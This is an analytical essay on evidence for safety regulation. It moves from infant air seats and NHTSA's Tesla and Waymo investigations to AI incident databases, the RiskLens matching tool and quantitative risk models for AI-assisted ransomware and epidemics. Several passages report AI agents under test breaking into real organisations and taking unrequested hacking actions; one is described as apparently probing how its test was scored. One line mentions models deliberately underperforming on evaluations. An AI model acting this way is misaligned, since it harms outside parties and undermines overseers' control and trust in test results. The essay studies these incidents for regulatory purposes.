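Suppose, with invented numbers, that seats would save one infant every two years, that infants take 6 million trips a year on a lap, and that a family that switches to driving covers 300 miles. At the road death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, the break-even share $d^*$ is about 2.5%. If one family in 20 drove instead, the extra driving would kill about two people for every infant the seats saved.

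The 2.5% threshold is quite low. Two parents with a baby would have to buy three tickets instead of two, which raises their fare by half if the baby pays full price. But parents of young children may also drive more carefully than average. If their death rate per mile is half the normal one, the threshold doubles to 5%. Only families who drive instead of flying count towards the threshold. Parents who cancel the trip avoid both risks, and some routes, such as New York to London, can't be driven.

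The FAA's result therefore depends mainly on how many parents would drive rather than pay for a seat, and the NTSB doubted that enough would do so to cancel out the benefit. Airlines could also change the result by discounting infant seats. If a baby's seat cost half the normal fare, the family would pay 25% more instead of 50%, and fewer families would drive. The FAA's calculation is thus a better argument against requiring full-price seats than against requiring seats at all.

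Later accident records could hardly settle the dispute. On the invented figures, it would take decades of crashes to show that the seats saved anyone, and nobody could pick out one extra road death a year among tens of thousands. Airline bookings would be more useful. If some airlines charged for infants and others did not, an analyst could see how many families stopped flying and survey them about how they travelled instead.

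## Does evidence from incidents carry over to AI?

NHTSA's crash-reporting order already applies to self-driving software in cars. It covers driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and automated driving, which does all the driving in the conditions its makers designed it for. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025.

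A company must report a serious crash within five days if either kind of software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A crash counts as serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, a cyclist or another unprotected person. The 30 seconds allow for moments when software and driver are handing over control, or when the driver is unsure which is driving. For automated driving, companies must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow and, once a month, some less serious ones.

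NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year and allows two hours for each (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). Including updates, the reports would take 19,208 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that would cost the whole industry less than $4 million a year, so the reporting order resembles the cheap, evidence-gathering requirements that Casper and colleagues recommend for AI.

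NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and declined to add near misses or mileage to it, partly because of the extra work. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. The order does not collect the near misses on which the NRC's precursor programme depends, so if a car runs a red light and hits nobody, NHTSA will probably find out only if somebody complains or a journalist writes about it.

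### The Autopilot recall

In August 2021 NHTSA began to investigate Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* gives the reason as "an accumulation of crashes".

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an analysis of 956 crashes. The investigators set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died.

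Without mileage data, those figures can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than an ordinary driver, but NHTSA's case did not depend on that comparison. Its investigators also tested the cars and compared them with other makers' vehicles. They found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving but did little to keep the driver's attention on the road, and the crashes were evidence of the harm that resulted.

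In December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of which could be repaired with a software update that strengthened the warnings to drivers. Under American law a carmaker must report and fix a safety defect, so the recall worked much like a safety requirement that applied to only one company. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the number of repaired vehicles at 2,007,492, or 98.8%. The recall was quick to carry out, whereas Congress gave the railroads seven years to install automatic brakes.

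It is less clear that the repair worked. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another, into the recall, the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, we can't tell whether 20 crashes in about four months means that the update had failed or that it had prevented most of the crashes that would otherwise have happened.

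### What later incidents have led to

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Ott (2026), in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports 58 incidents at first and 62 by December. The investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles, so NHTSA acted on about one report for every 50,000 cars.

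Another Tesla feature lets owners move a parked car with a phone. It had about 100 reported crashes among nearly 2.6 million vehicles, or one for every 26,000, about twice as many per car. But these crashes happened at low speed and hurt nobody, and NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2026, after Tesla had updated the software (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)). The agency was evidently doing a small and sensible piece of modelling, weighing how badly each kind of failure could end as well as how often it happened.

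NHTSA has also moved a separate investigation, into how Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility, to the stage that can precede a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*. Hill and Parkinson reported further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need those items to tell whether two crashes had the same cause.

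The robotaxi company Waymo had the same difficulty as Tesla in showing that a repair worked. It finished a software update in November 2025 to stop its cars from breaking the rules around school buses. A year later, CBT News reported that NHTSA was examining the update because most known incidents had happened after it.

A regulator who relied only on crash reports would miss some incidents. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A patient may die because an ambulance was blocked, even if there was no collision to report.

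Nearly all of this action has addressed a particular fault in a particular company's cars. General requirements have come much more slowly. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that the government was responding to mishaps by developing rules on how driverless cars must behave. According to a notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website, NHTSA still plans to ask the public how it should test automated driving. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards. Five years of crash reports have been good for finding faults, but the agency has not yet been able to work out from them how safe a driverless car has to be.

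### Agents that reached real targets

AI agents have a much shorter record of incidents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack, although all were supposed to be isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured.

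The first incident had political effects almost at once. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that by 23 July a member of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has produced something closer to a rate. In 10 of its 122 test runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%), agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The interval is fairly narrow compared with those for rare accidents, because the failure was common and the institute knew the exact number of runs. But the agents ran with safeguards switched off, so an ordinary user's agent might take such actions far less often. The interval also assumes that the runs were independent. If many of them shared a task or a model,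 the real uncertainty is greater.

### What AI incident databases count

Most other AI incidents reach the public through databases that volunteers and researchers compile. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm, and AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) used 2,034 AIAAIC records, 346 for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months.

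The monthly number of incidents therefore rose from about 19 to about 84. As with the air traffic controllers' errors, the rise may partly reflect better reporting, and the researchers may have gathered the later records more thoroughly. If use grew more than about 4.4-fold over the same period, incidents per use fell, but the database has no figures on use.

The entries also differ so much that a total count of them means little. In one, an insurer's subsidiary used AI in decisions to stop paying for patients who reportedly still needed care. In another, users of a chatbot service could read other people's private conversations. A third describes researchers who got a chatbot to write convincing phishing emails as a demonstration, not an attack. A fourth is about a dispute over where a company got the pictures it used to train an image generator.

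The incident databases also omit many cases. A criminal who gets useful help from a chatbot has no reason to report it. A company that catches an agent misbehaving in a private test may tell nobody, and outsiders learned much of what they know about the July incidents from the companies' own disclosures. Near misses seldom make the news. The databases are therefore more useful for identifying the ways AI has failed than for estimating how often it fails.

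Mandatory reporting of incidents would help. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, and suggest that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks it uncovers. They would also base policy on modelling, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, because AI science is too young to supply the controlled trials that medicine relies on.

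### Matching old incidents to new products

The developer of a new AI product has no incidents of its own to learn from, so it must decide which of other people's failures are relevant. RiskLens is an attempt to automate that decision. It compares 10,443 AI products with the 2,034 incidents and identifies the incidents of most concern for each product.

Tang and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort every product and incident into categories under eight headings, such as the type of technology, the field in which people use it and the kind of user. For a given product and incident, let $m_i$ be 1 if they fall into the same category under heading $i$, and 0 if they do not. Let $t$ measure how similar their written descriptions are. RiskLens gives the pair a relevance score of

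$\sigma\left(\sum_i \beta_i m_i + \beta_t\, t + b\right)$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $b$ come from 50,000 example pairs, which GPT-4o had rated for relevance. One of the system's better suggestions was for a digital wallet. It proposed the chatbot service that had exposed private conversations, which has little to do with money but shows how one customer might come to see another's records.

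The researchers tested RiskLens against a simpler system that only compared descriptions. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o chose RiskLens's suggestion 212 times out of 246 (86%). For products that appeared after the training data ended, it chose RiskLens's suggestion 85% of the time.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. RiskLens learned what counts as relevant from GPT-4o's ratings, and GPT-4o then judged whether RiskLens's suggestions were relevant, so the test favoured RiskLens. The researchers knew this and checked 50 comparisons by hand. One of them made the choices and another verified them, and these choices matched GPT-4o's 86% of the time. With so small a sample, true agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%. The check makes it unlikely that the ratings are nonsense, but it can't show that a failure at one company will happen at another, because the study didn't follow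 the products to see whether the predicted failures occurred.

After interviews with 21 users, the researchers added 13 headings, including the mechanism of the failure and the safeguards already in place. Matching on mechanism counted for less than half as much as matching on the setting in which people use the product, and matching on safeguards counted for even less. These weights reflect GPT-4o's ratings, and some of the weight may be split between overlapping headings. A safety engineer would probably reverse that order, because the same faulty brake can fail in the same way in a car or a lorry, whatever the vehicle carries.

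Tang and colleagues similarly write that the usefulness of an old incident depends on explaining why the failure could happen in the new setting, and that recording that a safeguard exists does not show whether it would interrupt the failure. RiskLens may be a good way to find incidents that a developer should think about, but it would be a poor basis for making a safeguard compulsory.

### When does an old incident count as evidence?

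An incident in one AI system can support a requirement for another if six conditions hold. The systems must fail by the same mechanism and change slowly enough for the record to stay relevant. The exposure must be known, and the failures must be independent. The incident must lead towards the harm people fear, and the safeguard must stop it from getting that far. Almost no real case fully meets all six conditions, and some requirements need only a few of them.

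OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's breached three organisations, in both cases acting against real targets during a test. This suggests that the models or the testing methods share a weakness. But the causes may differ. Anthropic's staff had configured their tests wrongly, and better configuration might have prevented its incidents but not OpenAI's. An investigator can usually trace a car crash to a sensor or a switch, but a language model's logs may show every step an agent took without making clear why it took those steps.

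A more familiar objection is that AI changes quickly. Developers replace their best models every few months, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what a model can do also depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. GPT-4o classed 1% of the products in RiskLens's earlier group as autonomous agents, compared with 18% in the later group. Incident records from 2024 therefore largely concern different systems from those now in use.

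An analyst can allow for this by giving old evidence less weight, but this makes the estimate less precise. Suppose an agent has had 10 incidents in a million runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 18 per million. If the developer then replaces the model, the analyst might give the old record a tenth of its weight, counting it as one incident in 100,000 runs. The best estimate is still 10 per million, but the interval widens to between 0.3 and 56 per million.

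Some faults persist across versions, though. Tesla's Autopilot problem lay in how the car monitored the driver, so NHTSA found it in every model and hardware generation, and years of software updates had not removed it. If AI agents overstep their instructions because of something basic in how developers train them, the next model may well do it too.

AI companies could in principle measure exposure better than almost any other industry. A drug company doesn't know how many people took its pills, but an AI developer can log every run on its own computers. However, developers have no duty to publish the totals, and there is no agreed unit for them, since one run may last a minute and another a week. Developers also can't log the runs of a model that users have downloaded to their own machines.

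Failures of AI agents are often not independent, because copies of one model share its flaws and a single cause can make hundreds of them misbehave together. This weakens arguments about how often failures happen. If the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had been 700 independent failures in a year, the interval for the yearly average would have been about 650 to 750. They are better treated as one event, for which the interval is 0.03 to 5.57. But a shared flaw also makes one incident stronger evidence that other copies can fail in the same way. CISA relies on this reasoning when it orders agencies to fix a program after a single known attack.

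It is harder to judge whether the incident leads towards the feared harm. People mostly fear that agents will escape human control and do great damage, for instance to power grids or hospitals. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the test was scored, which is a long way from such harm. Even so, the attack seems closer to a small gas leak at an oil refinery than to a sprained ankle there, which is no guide to explosions. An agent that does serious harm will usually have to get into systems it has no permission to enter, as these agents did. But the NRC can call an event a precursor because it has a map of the steps from a failed valve to a melted core, and no one has an agreed map of this kind for AI agents.

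The safeguard also has to work, and the car cases give reason for caution because NHTSA had to investigate the repairs at both Tesla and Waymo. Safeguards are easier to test in AI, since a laboratory can repeat a test with the safeguard switched on as often as it likes, while nobody can stage hundreds of train crashes to test a brake. If agents continued to take unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs in a row would be about 1.5%, so a modest experiment could detect a large improvement. However, it would measure the safeguard only against the failures that occur in the test, and a new model might fail in other ways.

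### Keeping agents under test off the live internet

Incidents provide good support for one possible requirement, that developers test agents with hacking skills only on computers that cannot reach the live internet. At least two companies have had agents reach real targets during tests, and the British runs show that unsanctioned actions are not one-off events when safeguards are off. The incident is itself the harm, a break-in at an organisation that never agreed to take part, so no long chain of reasoning is needed to link them. Effective isolation should also stop an agent whatever its reasons for acting, so gaps in knowledge about why agents do this matter much less.

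The weak point is the word "sound". OpenAI's agents were supposedly isolated already, so a rule that only required companies to isolate their agents might have changed nothing. The incidents support requiring a company to show that the barrier holds, perhaps by letting outsiders try to get through it before the test begins. The company would have to show this again for each new model, because a more capable agent may get past a barrier that stopped the last one.

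The requirement would have drawbacks besides expense. A copy of the internet never exactly matches the original, so isolated tests may miss failures that appear only in real use, and the public would then be the first to encounter them. A regulator could allow supervised exceptions for that reason. It could also limit the requirement to tests of dangerous skills, since an agent that books flights must eventually be tested on real websites.

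The money is easier to weigh. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there would be three such break-ins a year without proper isolation, that isolation would prevent two of them, and that it would cost the industry $20 million a year. Isolation would pay for itself if the average break-in did more than $10 million of damage. If the average turned out to be $1 million, the regulator would have wasted some money and could drop the rule. The regulator would also find out fairly soon whether the rule was working, because if there were still three break-ins a year on average, the chance of a year with none would be only 5%. But companies would have to report every break-in, because unreported ones would make the rule look more effective than it was.

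### Refusing to help with novel pathogens

A regulator might require developers to prevent their models from helping anyone create a new pathogen. The safeguards might include training models to refuse such requests, screening what users ask, and checking the identity of researchers who need fuller answers. There is no publicly known case of anyone using an AI model to make and release a new pathogen. If the regulator waited for repeated incidents, as with the train brakes, the requirement would come only after epidemics had occurred.

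The absence of such cases is weak evidence of safety. If capable models had been available for four years without a catastrophe, that record alone could not rule out an annual probability of about 50%. Almost everyone thinks the probability is lower, but their reasons come from biology and from what they know about terrorists. If the annual probability were 1%, a regulator would wait 100 years on average for the first incident, which could kill more people than all the accidents described so far.

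Sceptics can fairly reply that we would also expect a record without incidents if AI help made no difference, either because the laboratory work is the hard part or because the few people with the skills don't want to use them to cause harm. When an AI refuses to answer a vaccine researcher's questions, the researcher also loses time, and that loss is as invisible as the benefit of refusals. A possible catastrophe can't justify every proposed precaution, because by that standard regulators would have to restrict biology textbooks as well.

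Older incidents support part of the argument. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and showed that someone may use a disease as a weapon. But the argument about AI also depends on how many people have the intention and lack only the knowledge, and the letters provide no evidence of that because no language model was involved. Counting the scams and phishing emails that people already write with AI would not help either. They are common because they are easy, and a large rise in their number would be compatible with almost any risk of an epidemic.

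Smaller events could be more relevant, such as the police arresting someone who had been following a model's instructions, or a developer finding that a user had asked worrying questions over several months and bought related equipment. One well-investigated case would prove that someone was trying to cause harm, and might show how much the model had contributed. Developers are well placed to notice such cases, and requiring them to report these confidentially would cost little compared with the safeguards.

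Even so, a blocked request is hard to interpret because the developer often can't tell whether it came from a murderer, a student, a novelist or a laboratory testing the safeguard. To treat it as a precursor, an analyst would need to know how likely the user was to continue, how much a full answer would have helped, and what else stood between that answer and an outbreak. The reports would supply some of those numbers, but the rest would have to come from experiments, experts and a model of the remaining steps.

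## How far can the risk from advanced AI be modelled?

Engineers can model a reactor accident because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable records for a language model, or for the criminals who might use one. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published a method that relies on benchmark scores and expert judgement instead. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI model can do.)

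### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start by choosing scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and kind of attack. Their categories for cybercrime allow 560 combinations. They keep a small number of plausible ones in which AI could help the attacker, most of them common in past attacks.

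They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers $N$, the number of attempts $A$ that each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage $D$ if it does. An attacker has to complete several steps to succeed, so the probability of success is a product, as it is along one branch of a reactor's event tree. The expected loss per year is

$N \times A \times (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_n) \times D$

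where $p_i$ is the probability of completing step $i$ after completing the steps before it. Experts find small steps easier to judge than large ones. But a detailed list of steps leaves out routes that an expert might have allowed for in a single broad estimate, so more detail doesn't always make the model more accurate.

The analysts first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics and past attacks. To estimate what AI changes, they show experts a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely a gang is to develop the malware it needs if this is the hardest task its AI model can solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. Murray and colleagues would also accept incidents as evidence at this stage, but they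 found reports of incidents involving AI too scarce.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, a technique nuclear engineers also use. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values together. After many thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the expected loss is.

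### A ransomware gang with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they describe most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through software that the company has not updated. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands a ransom. These are the estimates without AI:

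| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The ransom figure is an average that allows for the roughly 70% of victims who pay nothing.

Nobody has counted the gangs, so the analysts estimated their number. They assumed that 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks and that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through outdated software. This gave an estimate of about ten gangs, or between 1 and 40 with other plausible shares.

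The probability of success has a firmer basis in places, though much of it is also judgement. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its code once inside, a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, a 65% chance of reaching other machines, and an 80% chance of doing serious damage with the encryption. With the remaining steps included, 6.4% of attempts succeed. Multiplying everything gives

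$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million}$

a year. The analysts checked part of this against real payments. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per head as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms, and one estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled loss.

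To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts invited 43 security experts, of whom nine took part. This scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, which was too much work to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so the analysts had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented security specialists. They also used these simulated experts for the ransomware scenario, with the following results for the expected annual loss.

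| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in the benchmarks | $30 million | $2.9 billion |

The upper figure in the first row is about 200 times the lower one, whereas the top of the Reactor Safety Study's disputed range, a factor of five either way, was 25 times the bottom.

Subtracting the $102 million from these figures would not show how much AI adds to the loss. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses together, while the simulation also includes the extremes of every range, so the simulation would give a wide spread of losses even if AI changed nothing. The amount AI adds matters for regulation because a safeguard on AI models can prevent only that part of the loss.

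Suppose such a safeguard would cut the total loss by a tenth and cost $10 million a year. It would save less than $1 million a year at the bottom of the range for October 2025 and $175 million a year at the top. Nobody could decide from these figures alone whether to require it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Where the cyber estimates are weakest

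The human experts expected AI to increase the loss by much more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much. The two groups broadly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of gangs. The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard.

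In two of the nine scenarios, the modelled harm from attacks is lower with AI of October 2025 than without AI. One is espionage by the most capable states. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might get in the way of such skilled attackers, which is possible. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the largest losses from the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

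The benchmarks are also only loosely related to crime. Both consist of hacking problems, and neither tests how well a model negotiates a ransom. The analysts used the benchmark with cryptography tasks for the negotiation step because good encryption may strengthen a gang's bargaining position, but they acknowledged that it was a poor fit.

Some omissions could matter more than any single estimate. The model assumes that attackers can get around an AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve theirs. It also gives zero probability to routes the analysts didn't model, because it lacks the line for "other" scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick added to their table. In their account of the method, Murray and colleagues add that testers may underestimate what an AI model can do, either because they don't try hard enough or because the AI model deliberately performs badly. That would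 lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

### Broad bands and wider coverage

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also borrow from nuclear engineering, but they think assessors shouldn't aim for precise probabilities when events have little or no history. They ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten.

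Wisakanto and colleagues give two reasons why the usual engineering calculation doesn't carry over to advanced AI. First, an analyst can divide a power grid into generators, lines and circuit breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into comparable parts. Second, the system changes as developers retrain it, and it may find ways of meeting its objective that its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

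Their assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook turns the results into a report card. This approach should catch kinds of harm that nine detailed cyber scenarios would miss, but Murray and colleagues say it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

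Probability bands show uncertainty better than a three-digit figure, but they widen quickly when analysts multiply them. The likelihood of harm in this framework is the probability that a capability exists, times the probability that somebody misuses it, times the probability that harm follows. If each of these is between one in 100 and one in 10, the product is between one in a million and one in 1,000. A regulator might have good reason to ignore a one-in-a-million risk but act urgently on a risk of one in 1,000.

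### A forecast of epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about AI and epidemics, with responses from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records on other subjects. They estimated the chance that, in a given year, people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000.

The experts' median estimate was about 0.3%. It rose to about 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell to about 0.4% when they also assumed that governments made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that developers protected their models against misuse.

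These figures cover most of what a full modelled case needs: an event, its minimum size, and its probability with and without safeguards. The safeguards lower the annual probability by 1.1 percentage points, which for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths would save an average of 1,100 lives a year. At $10 million per life, they would be worth up to $11 billion a year. Even if the experts had overestimated the effect tenfold, safeguards costing less than $1.1 billion a year would be worth more than they cost.

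An engineer would still find little to inspect in these expert estimates. A reactor's core damage frequency is calculated using a fault tree, so a critic can dispute the failure rate of a single valve. But two biologists who both answer 1.5% may have quite different attackers, diseases and obstacles in mind. A median also does not show how far above it the highest answers lie, although a few much higher estimates could greatly increase the expected number of deaths.

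The estimate with safeguards is also hard to use to justify a requirement on AI developers alone. DNA screening, one of the safeguards, would hinder even people who have never used AI, so it may account for much of the fall from 1.5% to 0.4%. The experts would have to estimate the effect of each safeguard separately before a regulator could tell how much the AI safeguards would reduce the risk.

Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that an existing model had already done so. Their estimate of 1.5% could still be right, because predicting when AI will pass a test is different from predicting what terrorists could do with it. But the higher figure may already apply, and experts in biology are not necessarily good at predicting AI.

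Waiting will hardly help to decide between the two probabilities, because the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the annual probability is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

### Testing the inputs

Researchers can test some of the steps even when they can't test the final probability. One step in the argument about epidemics is that AI helps untrained people do difficult laboratory work. According to Murray and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti modelled how much the risk from a lone terrorist would rise if AI raised the share of science undergraduates who could make viruses as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points.

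A randomised trial published in 2026 measured something close to that input. It gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a biology laboratory, modelled on the work of building a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other 76 had only the internet. On the main outcome, completing the core tasks, four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

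With so few successes, the true effect of AI could range from lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by 7. The trial is therefore good evidence against an increase of 10 points for these people, tasks and models. It can't rule out that AI doubled their success rate, which might matter a great deal if many people were trying.

Neither rate is the probability of an attack, because the trial didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could obtain what they needed, or how far a disease would spread. It also didn't test trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they can already do the manual work. The AI models in the trial are more than a year old, so a regulator should use the result to revise the estimate for mid-2025 and be much more careful about applying it to newer models.

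A test can also measure what an AI agent does without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, through simulated hacking tasks before its release. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.

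Comparing the two rates is more useful than looking at either alone. If both models faced the same test, Astra completed such attacks between four and five times as often as Sol. But the rates count only completed attacks, so they combine a model's tendency to attack with its ability to succeed. Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3% of the time and failed at some of them. A regulator would want to know whether Sol tried less often or failed more often, because making a model less capable is a different safeguard from making it stay within its instructions.

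The institute measured the 29.2% rate with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, on tasks that gave Astra an opportunity to attack, in a simulation where nobody outside could be harmed. The rate is therefore not the share of Astra's ordinary users who will cause an attack. To estimate the risk from this rate, an analyst would need to know how often agents in real use meet similar opportunities, how often the filters stop an attack, and how much damage a successful attack does. If 100,000 runs a year offered such an opportunity and the filters stopped 99% of the attacks, the rate would imply about 290 attacks a year, or about three if only 1,000 runs did.

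### Is an uncalibrated probability worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that no past data exist to calibrate a probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, so anyone can check whether it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance, but nobody can check forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened in this way.

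Choosing forecasters with good records on other questions only partly helps. Suppose a forecaster gives many unlikely events a 0.3% chance, and we want to know whether such events happen 1.5% of the time. By the rule of three, about 200 of those forecasts would have to pass without an event before we could rule out 1.5% with 95% confidence. Few people have made that many forecasts of rare events, and a good record on elections or wars may not carry over to epidemics.

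The objection is much weaker for AI risks that already cause regular losses. Criminals carry out ransomware attacks every week, and Murray and colleagues point out that a model which predicts ten times the damage is probably wrong if damage doesn't rise. In one of their scenarios, they predict that once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, gangs will launch substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. They want to record such predictions before experiments that could refute them. Comparing the predictions with what happens would be messy, because attackers' AI and victims' defences both keep changing, but it could still show that a model is wrong.

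For unprecedented disasters, the usual reply is that regulators rely on an estimate even if they don't write it down. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and could prevent an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million per life. A regulator who rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if it would lower the annual probability of the epidemic by less than 0.1 percentage points, the break-even point. Stating that belief lets other people challenge it. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing their numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

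This reply shows why an explicit estimate is useful for an argument, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate. Publishing a number also has a drawback, since people tend to repeat it without its range, as they did with the summary of the Reactor Safety Study. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still support a safeguard that would be worth having at any probability from 0.1% to 10%, and oppose one that is worth having only if the probability is exactly 1.5%. In practice, the two sides disagree less about cheap safeguards with large benefits than about expensive ones whose value depends on a disputed probability.

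### Ranking, comparing and setting limits

Risk models hold up best against these objections when they are used to compare safeguards within one scenario. The expected loss in the ransomware model is a product, so halving any factor halves the loss, whatever the other factors are. Suppose faster software updates would cut the gang's chance of getting in from 60% to 30%, and better backups would cut its chance of doing serious damage from 80% to 60%. The updates would prevent half the loss and the backups a quarter. These proportions would be the same with 40 gangs instead of ten, but they would change if the gangs responded to the updates by stealing passwords, a route the scenario leaves out.

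The comparison works only when the safeguards' effects differ clearly. The simulated experts thought AI of October 2025 would most likely raise the gang's chance of running its code from 50% to 61%, and its yearly attempts from 200 to 215. On those figures, a safeguard that removed AI's help with running code would cut the loss by about 18%, and one that removed its help with launching more attacks would cut it by 7%. But the simulated experts' range for the chance of running the code was 10% to 92%, so the second safeguard could easily be the more effective one.

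Ranking whole scenarios is less reliable, because the errors differ between scenarios. The simulated experts underestimated quantities more than probabilities, and the narrow ranges they gave distorted the espionage scenario in particular. A ranking is still good enough for deciding what to study next. If the number of gangs accounts for much of the uncertainty, a better count of gangs may be more useful than another benchmark.

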